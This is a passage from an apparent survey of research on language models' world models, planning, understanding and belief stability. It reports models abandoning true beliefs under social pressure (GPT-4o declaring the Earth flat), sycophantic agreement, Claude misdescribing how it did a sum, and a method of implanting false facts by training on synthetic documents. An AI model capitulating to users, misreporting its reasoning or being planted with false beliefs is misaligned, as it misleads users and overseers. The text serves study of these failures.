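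Li and colleagues did the equivalent with activations. To change a white disc on E6 to black, for example, they adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc as black, then checked which moves the network predicted. They had to repeat the change at each later layer because the next layer tended to restore the original colour. In 1,000 positions, the predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the change. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is especially good evidence because the network can't have learned those positions from its training games.

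In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board. Learning such features may therefore not be peculiar to networks that play only Othello.

### A bag of heuristics

Millière and Buckner report later research suggesting that Othello-GPT learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined result is nearly always right. A person following a list of Othello moves would probably instead start with the four opening discs and update the board after each move. One of the network's rules applies when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is wrong whenever B4 already belongs to the player, and later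 layers then have to correct the error. It also works only in that part of the board, so the network needs other rules for the same pattern elsewhere.

The design of these networks may partly explain the shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz point out that attention at the third layer can use only what the network has worked out about earlier tokens by that depth. If Othello-GPT finishes working out the board for move 20 at the sixth layer, its first layer can't use that board when it processes move 21. The model has to reconstruct much of the position each time, and a pile of shortcuts may be the best way to do that in eight layers. A reasoning model could get around this by writing out the board after every move and reading it back.

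### Tests with taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested coherence without looking inside the network. They first showed that a high rate of legal moves can be nearly worthless as evidence of a world model. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, where play continues until the board is full, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

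They therefore looked at longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same street corner, a model with a proper map should accept the same onward routes from both. If they lead to different corners, the model should accept some onward route from one that it rejects from the other. The team represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, and trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. One network was trained on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random routes.

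| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe can read the location | Score for treating the same place alike | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Shortest in simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random wanderings | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

A perfect map would score 1 in the fourth column. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time when there were no detours, but it rarely recovered when a detour forced it off that route. A visitor who has memorised the way from the station to the hotel has a similar problem when the police close a road.

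Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the third network's directions implied. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few mistakes could explain this, they added random mistakes to correct directions at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those directions was much closer to the real Manhattan.

The Othello network trained on random games did well on the same tests and kept playing almost perfectly after forced detours, so a bag of heuristics can produce very coherent behaviour. A second network, which Li's team had trained on about 112,000 championship games, did badly, often failing to treat two openings that led to the same board as equivalent. Yet Beckmann and Queloz cite this network as evidence of integrated understanding, because its predictions depended on squares far from the move, as an expert's choices would.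 It may have learned a good deal about strategy without a reliable record of the position.

In the same paper, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about who sits in which of three seats when the clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted different further clues for each, and it scored only 0.21 on treating such sets alike. Only models took the test. A human comparison would be useful, because people also lose track of which possibilities a set of clues leaves open.

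### Tests with planetary orbits

A network can also learn to predict something very accurately without learning why it happens. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions of where planets would go were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law says that the force is

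F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had been using this law should have needed few examples. Instead its forces were poor, and the formulas that best fitted them were nonsense. The team repeated the fitting on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, one of which depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and didn't mention distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

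The same researchers ran a related test on Othello, giving each board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1 and training networks on a few labelled games. A network that learned in terms of the board would give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. A network that had already learned Othello and one that had never been trained on it both scored 0.70 on this measure. Networks trained to write out the whole board often got squares wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. They had apparently kept as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move. This doesn't contradict the probe results, because information can be readable in a network even if the network doesn't rely on it when learning something new.

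*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with the planets to the way the network received its data. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were no more related than distant ones. Even after training, the network encoded only roughly which bins were near each other, and working out a force that depends on distance requires knowing the distances.

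Liu and colleagues gave the network ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to its training data so that small errors wouldn't build up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. Finally they let it see only the most recent positions. Newton's laws need no more than that, because over a short time Δt the next position is roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)Δt²/|r(t)|³,

where r is the planet's position measured from the sun and M is the sun's mass. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse to, and the network now developed representations of force.

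The result suggests that these networks can learn mechanics but may not when another method predicts equally well. Kepler predicted orbits very accurately without Newton's law. Language models also use tokens and long contexts, the features that caused trouble here, but they were trained on thousands of textbooks that contain Newton's law, so the question for them is whether they use a law they can state.

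### People and models following the same stories

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested people and language models on the same short stories, in which characters carried objects from place to place. Each story ended with a question about where one object was. The simplest stories had one object in one place, and the hardest ones given to people had three objects moving among three places. The 48 human participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer.

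People were right 75% of the time when they had to name the place and 79% when they chose between two places. Their accuracy on the first task fell from 87% for the simplest stories to 65% for the hardest. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no clear difference, so the difficulty seems to have come from the number of things to track. Two models with about 70 billion weights were almost always right, whatever the difficulty. The accuracy of Pythia, a family of older research models, rose from 54% with 70 million weights to 90% with 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Drożdż and Heilbron also tested the models on stories about invented objects with made-up names. The models did about as well on these, so they weren't just guessing based on where an object is usually found.

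The models had one advantage over people, who presumably had to rely on memory, because a model can look back at every word of the story while it answers. The comparison shows that models can track a situation better than hurried readers, but not that they do it in the same way. The smaller models did resemble people in getting worse as the stories got more complicated.

Understanding a situation also takes more than tracking objects. Keller and Eisenmann describe a story in which somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, could say that the person would expect chocolate, but it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. Pi and colleagues found that many errors like this disappeared when the story spelled out that the person could see into the bag. The model could represent a mistaken belief, but it had failed to infer that people can see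 what is in a transparent bag.

### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think that understanding is a matter of grasping connections, and they distinguish three kinds by what a model connects:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects the many ways in which one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When they forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.
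- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and keeps the changeable ones up to date. Othello-GPT's record of the board is their main example.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule. The small network that stopped memorising sums and learned a general method for clock arithmetic had reached this level, on one narrow subject.

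This helps explain why people talk past each other about whether models understand. The orbit network had learned many facts about where planets go but not the principle behind them. Another model might learn a principle but apply it badly.

Beckmann and Queloz also claim that a person who finds a principle that covers every case tends to rely on it, while a model keeps using memorised answers, shortcuts and general methods side by side. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic give an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated that the answer was somewhere in the nineties, while another computed from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

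People may not be so different from models. Most adults know some sums by heart, estimate others and work out the rest on paper, and they can't always say which they did. Beckmann and Queloz compare models with people mainly through philosophical accounts of understanding, not by giving both the same sums. Their claim matters most for trust, because even if a model gets a hundred cases right, a user can't assume that the same mechanism will handle the next one.

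### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that danger in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The title refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great. The researchers argue that a teacher can conclude from a few exam questions that a student understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways and the questions catch them. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may pass the same exam without understanding the concept.

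"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were right 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models had to recognise examples of it, produce an example, or edit one. On a scale where 0 means no mistakes and 1 means no better than chance, their failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. Since guessing whether something is an example is right half the time, 0.55 means that about 27% of those answers were wrong.

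In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme, so it had failed to apply a rule it could explain and check.

The weak point is the assumption about people, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks, and some students can define a Nash equilibrium but not find one. In their other test, which doesn't depend on this assumption, they asked models to produce an example of a concept and later asked the same models whether it was one. On the same scale, inconsistency averaged 0.22. It was highest in GPT-4o, at 0.64, and close to zero in reasoning models such as o3-mini, which could check their work before answering. This suggests that at least some of the failures happen because models don't apply knowledge they have.

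### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model produces one token at a time, but it could still choose a later word before writing the words that lead up to it. Anthropic tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised until the end of the line and then looked for a rhyme, or picked "rabbit" first.

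The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", with earlier words that fit that ending. They tried such substitutions on 25 poems, and the new line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. The intervention is convincing evidence of planning because it changed the words leading up to the last word as well as the last word itself.

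Not all models do this. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani et al., 2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, improvised on the same kind of poem. On programming problems it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes even from one token to the next. Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that larger models in the Qwen-3 family planned more. The models often had a rhyme ready in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

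Choosing a rhyme is a modest kind of planning, because the model needs only a rhyming word and other words that lead to it. Planning in a game also means considering how the opponent will respond. Millière and Buckner point out that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves in this way, and its training didn't require it to, since it only had to predict legal moves. By contrast, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela Chess Zero, which plays to win, represents the best moves for later in the game, and that in some positions its choice depends on them. Leela isn't a language model, but it is also a transformer, so a network of this design can learn to look ahead within a single pass.

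### Blocksworld

The most cited test of longer plans is PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its best-known task is Blocksworld, in which a robot arm has to rearrange blocks into a given stack. The arm can lift one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The right plan is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Putting A on B before moving B onto C would achieve half of the goal but would then have to be undone. A program checks every plan, so a plan that only sounds plausible gets no credit.

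The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules but changes the words. For example, picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting one block on another becomes "overcome". The two versions are logically identical, so a planner that used only the rules would do equally well on both.

| Who was tested | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 78% | not tested |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 34% | 4% |
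| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 63% | 1% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 98% | 53% |

Kambhampati's group concluded from the early scores that language models retrieved plans similar to ones in their training text. Much higher scores from o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, weakened that conclusion, although it solved only 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp then tested GPT-5 on harder problems from a planning competition, which again included Blocksworld. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-known conventional planning program. Disguising the words still lowered its score, but by less than it had for earlier models. Developers have released considerably stronger models since.

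Models do worse on disguised problems, which shows that they don't plan by rules alone, but people may not either. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which people solve a logical puzzle much more easily when it is about under-age drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers, and in which language models show similar effects. The disguised problems also use words like "attack" and "overcome", which are worse than meaningless words because they suggest the wrong things. People would surely find the disguised version harder too, but Kambhampati's group didn't measure how much harder.

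### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models had a more basic limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested models on puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary models on easy puzzles but did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain difficulty, both failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle hardly helped.

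Within days, Alex Lawsen wrote a reply that listed the model Claude Opus as co-author. He argued that the models Apple tested had run into the limit on how much they could write. Lawsen later said that the reply had started partly as a joke and contained mistakes. But it also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the models had lost marks for not solving them. And when Lawsen asked for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of moves, the models could write one.

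The output limit explains only part of the result. The shortest solution with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If each move takes about ten tokens, ten disks need about 10,000 tokens and 13 disks need about 82,000. The models could write about 64,000 tokens, so the limit would matter only from 13 disks upwards, yet they were already failing at around ten. Small slips may explain more, because Apple's scoring gave no credit for a solution with even one wrong move. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 77% chance of completing the 255 moves for eight disks correctly, but only a 36% chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten. At 99% per move, the chance for eight disks is already below 8%.

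Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) tested the explanations in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When models could give their Tower of Hanoi moves a few at a time, so that length was no longer a problem, they still had trouble at around eight disks. But they solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers when the puzzles had solutions. So Apple was right that length didn't fully explain the Tower of Hanoi failures, and Lawsen was right that the river-crossing results were misleading.

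A model that can write the program but can't carry out the moves has the right method but doesn't apply it persistently or accurately enough, much as GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme but not follow it. A person who knows the method would also lose her place if she had to recite 1,023 moves without any disks in front of her. Apple's team didn't test people, so the collapse can't by itself show that models reason differently from them.

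### Planning with tools

By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They don't have to keep the whole state of the project in their activations, because the files and their own notes record most of it. People also work this way, and few programmers could work through a whole day's task in their heads before writing any code.

Completing long tasks is therefore good evidence that the whole system of model, notes and tools can plan, but weaker evidence that the model predicts far ahead. Trial and error often works in programming, where a failed test does little harm and an earlier version of a file is easy to restore. An agent that has to book a non-refundable flight or delete a database must predict the consequences before it acts. A better test of foresight would count how often agents avoid mistakes they can't undo.

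An agent may fail because it plans badly or because it has lost track of the situation. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) examines whether an agent's record of the world breaks down before its plans do as tasks get more complicated. A model may also build a representation of a situation described in its prompt but not use it in later predictions. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem, and its title suggests that a few worked examples can prompt the model to use the representation.

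### How people and models go about a problem

Comparing scores reveals little about how people and models solve problems, so some researchers have compared the steps they take. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models the same problems, from arithmetic to visual puzzles. Models generally wrote the most reasoning on the problems that took people longest. This suggests that similar things make a problem hard for both, though people and models could still solve it quite differently.

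*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta et al., 2025) compared the steps in more than 170,000 pieces of written reasoning by models with those in 54 records of people thinking aloud. People more often broke a problem into parts and then smaller parts, and stopped to ask whether their approach was working, while models more often went straight from one step to the next. The difference was greatest on open-ended problems, such as dilemmas and design tasks, where there is no program to check the answer.

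The human sample was small, and neither kind of record reliably shows the reasoning behind an answer, because people leave things out when they think aloud and a model's written steps may not be how it reached its answer. But Kargupta and colleagues also gave models guidance on how to structure their reasoning, which considerably improved their results on some of the complex problems. Those models could evidently organise their work more as people do, but did not do so without guidance.

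## Whether a model's beliefs hold under pressure

The chatbot agreed with the traveller who insisted that Australia's capital was Sydney, even though she gave it no evidence. A stable belief should survive that kind of challenge, even when the believer can't think of a reply. For example, most people who lose an argument with a flat-Earther still believe that the Earth is round.

### Why people protect some beliefs

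In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein compared some certainties to the hinges of a door, which have to stay put for the door to turn. One such certainty is "I have hands". A man who doubted it couldn't settle the matter by looking, because he would have no better reason to trust his eyes than to believe he has hands. Such certainties help determine what counts as evidence, rather than being based on evidence themselves.

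W. V. Quine described a person's beliefs as a web. A single piece of news can change a belief near the edge, such as where a friend lives. Many other beliefs depend on the ones near the centre, so anyone who gave up 2 + 2 = 4 would have to rethink every bill, measurement and head count. Unlike hinges, these central beliefs are still open to question, because Quine thought that people could in principle revise any belief.

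Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) draw on both ideas in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* to ask whether language models protect any beliefs in this way. They distinguish how central a belief is from how certain it is. A woman may be certain that she had toast for breakfast, but almost none of her other beliefs depend on it. They also cite psychologists who found that people defend beliefs tied to their identity, often by making up excuses, even while admitting that the evidence is against those beliefs. Protecting some beliefs is normal for humans, though not always rational.

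### Arguing models out of 2 + 2 = 4

Sokol's team chose five propositions that a model should be very reluctant to give up: the Earth is round, the Apollo landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. Each conversation began with a user asserting the opposite, which the models firmly rejected. The user then had up to twenty turns to change the model's mind, using four kinds of pressure:

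- **Doubts about knowledge:** the model only repeats its training data, which it has no way to check.
- **Appeals to trust:** a real friend would believe the user over anonymous texts.
- **Earlier concessions:** the model settled for 50% confidence in another claim, so it should do the same here.
- **Remarks on its tactics:** whenever the model would have to commit itself, it finds a graceful way to stop talking.

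None of this pressure is evidence about the shape of the Earth or the capital of Spain. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement, for example by saying "I can't say whether the Earth is round or flat". It could admit uncertainty as long as it kept affirming the truth, as in "I can't prove that the Earth is round, but it is". The researchers ignored replies that the model labelled as hypothetical.

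They first tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eight gave in, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough to persuade them. Some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after agreeing that they and the user were friends. GPT-4o declared the Earth flat and claimed that ships only recede into the distance rather than sink below the horizon.

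In February 2026 the team tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of these models pointed out the manipulation, rejected its premises, and held their position even when the user threatened to end the conversation. The researchers then argued that a model can't check its own reasoning without using that reasoning, so it has no grounds for rejecting any particular claim, including 2 + 2 = 5. Models that accepted the first step of this argument tended to accept the second. The most resistant gave way only when the user stopped discussing the claim and started describing how the model argued.

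The first step of that argument also applies to people, since nobody can check their own reasoning without reasoning. It doesn't follow that anyone should suspend judgement about 2 + 2, and Wittgenstein's hinges are one explanation of why not. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models had no such hinges under these conditions. The models kept their position until they ran out of rebuttals, which is how people treat a disputed claim.

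This shows that someone determined could talk every model out of its position, but not how easily. The team ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so in any single run. If a model gave way in 10% of independent runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in five would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

The researchers set the models to pick the most likely token each time, so the five runs were presumably more alike than this assumes. They don't report how often models gave way, or how often a model endorsed the falsehood rather than only suspending judgement. They also describe the procedure inconsistently, writing in one passage that every conversation ran for all twenty turns and in another that a conversation stopped once the model gave way. They didn't apply the same pressure to unimportant facts, so the models may still hold to 2 + 2 = 4 more firmly than to trivia.

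They tested no people either. Someone who spent twenty turns with a persistent sceptic might also end up saying that nobody really knows anything. The researchers predict that people would more often concede the argument and keep the belief. But some models apparently did this for a while too, because one of the scripted prompts is a complaint that the model says it doesn't "know" the claim and then insists that it reliably gives the right answer. Continued pressure seems to have made the models give up this defence.

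### Sycophancy

The October models' response to friendship looks like sycophancy, because friendship is no reason to think that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Sokol's team cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found this tendency across models trained on human feedback. A likely cause is that raters preferred replies that agreed with them, so training rewarded agreement as well as accuracy.

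Developers have since trained models against sycophancy. According to Sokol and colleagues, OpenAI reported post-training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and Anthropic described testing its Claude 4.5 models for sycophancy over several turns. Anthropic also trained the later Claude Opus 4.7 on synthetic data about users who push back. This fits the greater resistance to friendly pressure in February 2026, although the experiment can't show what caused it.

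A model can become less sycophantic without holding firmer beliefs. Training could teach it to keep its answer whenever a user objects, even when the user is right. Sokol's team suggest checking whether resistance carries over to kinds of pressure and propositions that developers haven't trained for. In their results it carried over only partly, since models that had learned to resist an appeal to friendship still gave in to a philosophical argument.

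Pressure can also come from other AI systems. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-30B on 995 questions that it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. One question was which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model always named Marcelo Viana until it read a discussion in which other agents agreed on Jacob Palis. With misleading context of this kind, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Answering consistently is evidently a poor guide to whether a model will keep its answer under pressure.

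Xu's team found a better guide in how well the model knew related facts, such as the rest of Viana's career. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by an average for the m related ones:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

For example, a model that always gets the main question right, and two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time, scores 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The researchers then tested facts from the top and bottom 35% of scores in four models by adding one misleading contribution from another agent. Accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percentage points for the high-scoring facts and by 23 to 29 for the low-scoring ones. This roughly fits Quine's web, in which well-connected facts are harder to dislodge.

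The experiment draws on Solomon Asch's studies in the 1950s, in which people often went along with a group that was obviously wrong about the length of a line. Xu and colleagues didn't test people on their own questions, which are also much more obscure than Asch's. A person could reasonably defer to several colleagues who agree on a name from a committee in 2012, since their agreement is some evidence, but it wouldn't be reasonable to defer to them if they said that 2 + 2 = 5.

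Even irrelevant statements can change a model's answers. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 open models a hundred statements about invented places, such as that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates, and then asked about real cities. The typical model withdrew about half of the true answers it had given without the invented statements. After statements about well-known fictional places such as Bikini Bottom, it withdrew about a quarter. However, models could also reply "neither true nor false", which counted as a withdrawal. After a hundred claims about places that don't exist, a model might well choose that reply because it has misjudged what kind of question it is answering.

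The same study used a probe to look for a matching change inside the models. It retrained the probe with the invented statements labelled as true, and fewer than 8% of the true statements then lost their "true" reading. But the study didn't take new readings from models that had just read the invented statements, so we can't infer much from the low figure about whether the models' inner states held firm when their answers changed.

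### Graded belief stability

A model may be equally confident of two claims and yet hold one of them less securely. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a model that believes both "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but hasn't ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden". The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb had proposed that a stable belief should stay probable enough on the assumption of anything else that the believer doesn't reject. Dies's team turn this all-or-nothing test into a measure of degree. For a belief P, graded stability is

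γ(P) = (number of other propositions x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of other propositions x),

where x ranges over everything else that the model believes or suspends judgement about, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P assuming x, and t is the threshold for belief.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and there are eleven propositions that a model doesn't reject, so each belief must hold up against the other ten. Two of the eleven are the claims above about Paris and Oslo, and two more are doubtful claims about Oslo.

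| What the model assumes | Probability of "Oslo is in Norway" | Probability of "Paris is in France" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| "Oslo is in Sweden" | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| "Oslo is a suburb of Stockholm" | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Any one of the other eight | 0.85 or more | 0.85 or more |
| **Graded stability** | **8/10 = 0.8** | **10/10 = 1** |

The two beliefs look equally strong until the model considers them alongside its other commitments.

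Dies's team measured this in 12 language models with 3 to 72 billion weights, using Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-way probe and statements about cities, medicines and words. They counted a statement as a belief if the probe classified it as true, and set the threshold at the lowest "true" score among those beliefs. For the conditional probabilities, they had the model process sentences of the form "Given x, P" and applied a probe to those.

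Average stability in the typical model was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. A statement's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The same statements tended to be unusually fragile across different models. Larger models weren't consistently more stable.

The researchers then checked whether fragile beliefs gave more ground in conversation. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and had a user disagree three times. If u₀ is the model's initial support for its answer and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are its support for the same answer after each challenge, the movement is

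M = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3.

For example, support that goes from 0.95 to 0.80, then 0.85, then 0.60 has a movement of 0.15. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%). If the combinations were independent and each equally likely to go either way, 30 or more would happen about once in 29,000 tries. They aren't independent, though, because all the models judged statements from the same collections.

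The effect was also small, with a median difference in movement between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on the subject. Only 11 of the 36 combinations gave a result precise enough to show that less stable beliefs moved more, and one showed the opposite. Movement includes increases in support as well as decreases, so a belief could move a lot without the model ever changing its answer. The 83.3% is therefore evidence that graded stability reflects something real about model behavior, but it isn't enough to predict which answers a user can overturn.

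It is less clear that stability here reflects how securely a model holds a belief. Most pairs of statements about cities concern different cities, and some of the statements that a model neither accepts nor rejects are about invented ones. Learning that the invented city of Norminsk is in Jamoates should not affect a model's belief that Surat is in India. If a probe's score for Surat drops anyway, the cause may be an odd sentence rather than a conflict like the one over Oslo. Dies and colleagues also warn against treating high stability as a goal, because a false belief that no evidence could change would score very well.

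### Implanted facts

Another way to study how firmly a model holds a belief is to give it a false one and then attack it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false claims, most of them in the model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a wrong result for a recent vote, and others were absurd. For each claim they wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it was true, and then compared three methods:

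- **Prompting:** another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers put the most effective one before the conversation.
- **Direct editing:** a program altered the weights that link a subject to a fact, for example the baking of cakes to a temperature of 350°F.
- **Training on synthetic documents:** another model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts that supported the claim, and the researchers trained Llama on them along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

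The researchers judged how deep the resulting beliefs were by three standards. The first was generality: a model should use the claim even when nobody mentions it. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven and expect bakeries to spend more on oven maintenance. The second was robustness, which they tested by telling the models that they had learned something false and should reason from first principles, asking them to find the mistake in a text that stated the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. The third was whether a probe would give similar results for the implanted claim and ordinary true statements.

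Direct editing did badly throughout. Prompted models used the false claims widely but often abandoned them under scrutiny. Models trained on synthetic documents both used and defended the claims, except for some of the most absurd ones. Some of these models tried to persuade their debate opponent, citing details from the invented world.

Two of the absurd claims show how uneven such a belief can be. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F. In its reasoning, a model trained on this claim recalled the common advice of 350°F, compared the two temperatures and still chose 450°F. The other was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. A model trained on this claim used the law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

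Quine's web suggests an explanation, since few other beliefs depend on how hot an oven should be, while the theory of orbits depends on the inverse square law. Slocum and colleagues also found that claims were harder to implant the less plausible they seemed to the original model. But they class both the oven and gravity claims as egregious, and the two examples come from different tests. Longer reasoning hardly weakened implanted claims of any kind, whereas asking the model to find mistakes often exposed the absurd ones. The gravity example may therefore mainly show that a model asked for criticism uses knowledge it doesn't use when answering an ordinary question. People can do the same, as when a proofreader repeats a common mistake in conversation but catches it on the page.

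To check whether the models were only pretending, the researchers also gave an unaltered model the description of the false world and told it to pretend the description was true. It did well on ordinary questions but gave up the claim much more often when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. Except for the most absurd claims, it also gave up claims more often than the models trained on documents did when a false answer would have caused somebody real harm. The trained models were evidently doing something other than following an instruction to pretend.

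What a model learns while pretending seems to stay within the pretence. In another version of the experiment, the model was trained on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend, and it didn't carry the false claim over into normal conversations. But a plain warning that the documents were false made little difference, except when the claims were absurd.

The probes produced mixed results. An ordinary truth probe mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to pick out the implanted falsehoods, detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones. Even when it succeeded, it may not have detected disbelief. It seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement sounded, and the synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do.

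In the follow-up study *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They counted answers that acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions about claims absent from training, the share of such answers rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 other claims. Claims in the tag held up less well against a user's objections than claims implanted by separate training. Sutradhar and Roger accept that behaviour alone can't distinguish believing a claim from going along with it, so they also looked for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's activations. These signs were about as rare for false claims in the tag as for true ones.

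### What giving way shows

If a model says the Earth is flat after twenty turns of conversation, it may have changed its mind. It may also be humouring the user or pretending, or it may never have had a belief about the Earth's shape. The words would be the same in each case, so a researcher has to look at what the model does next to tell them apart.

If a model's belief has changed, the model should plan according to the new belief for the rest of the conversation. On the usual flat-Earth map, Sydney and Santiago lie on opposite sides of the disc, so a model whose belief had changed should find the direct flight between them, about 13 hours, hard to explain. GPT-4o's account of the receding ships looks like it follows from a changed belief, but a storyteller could have written it too. Sokol and colleagues accept that the account is compatible with reasoning from a supposition.

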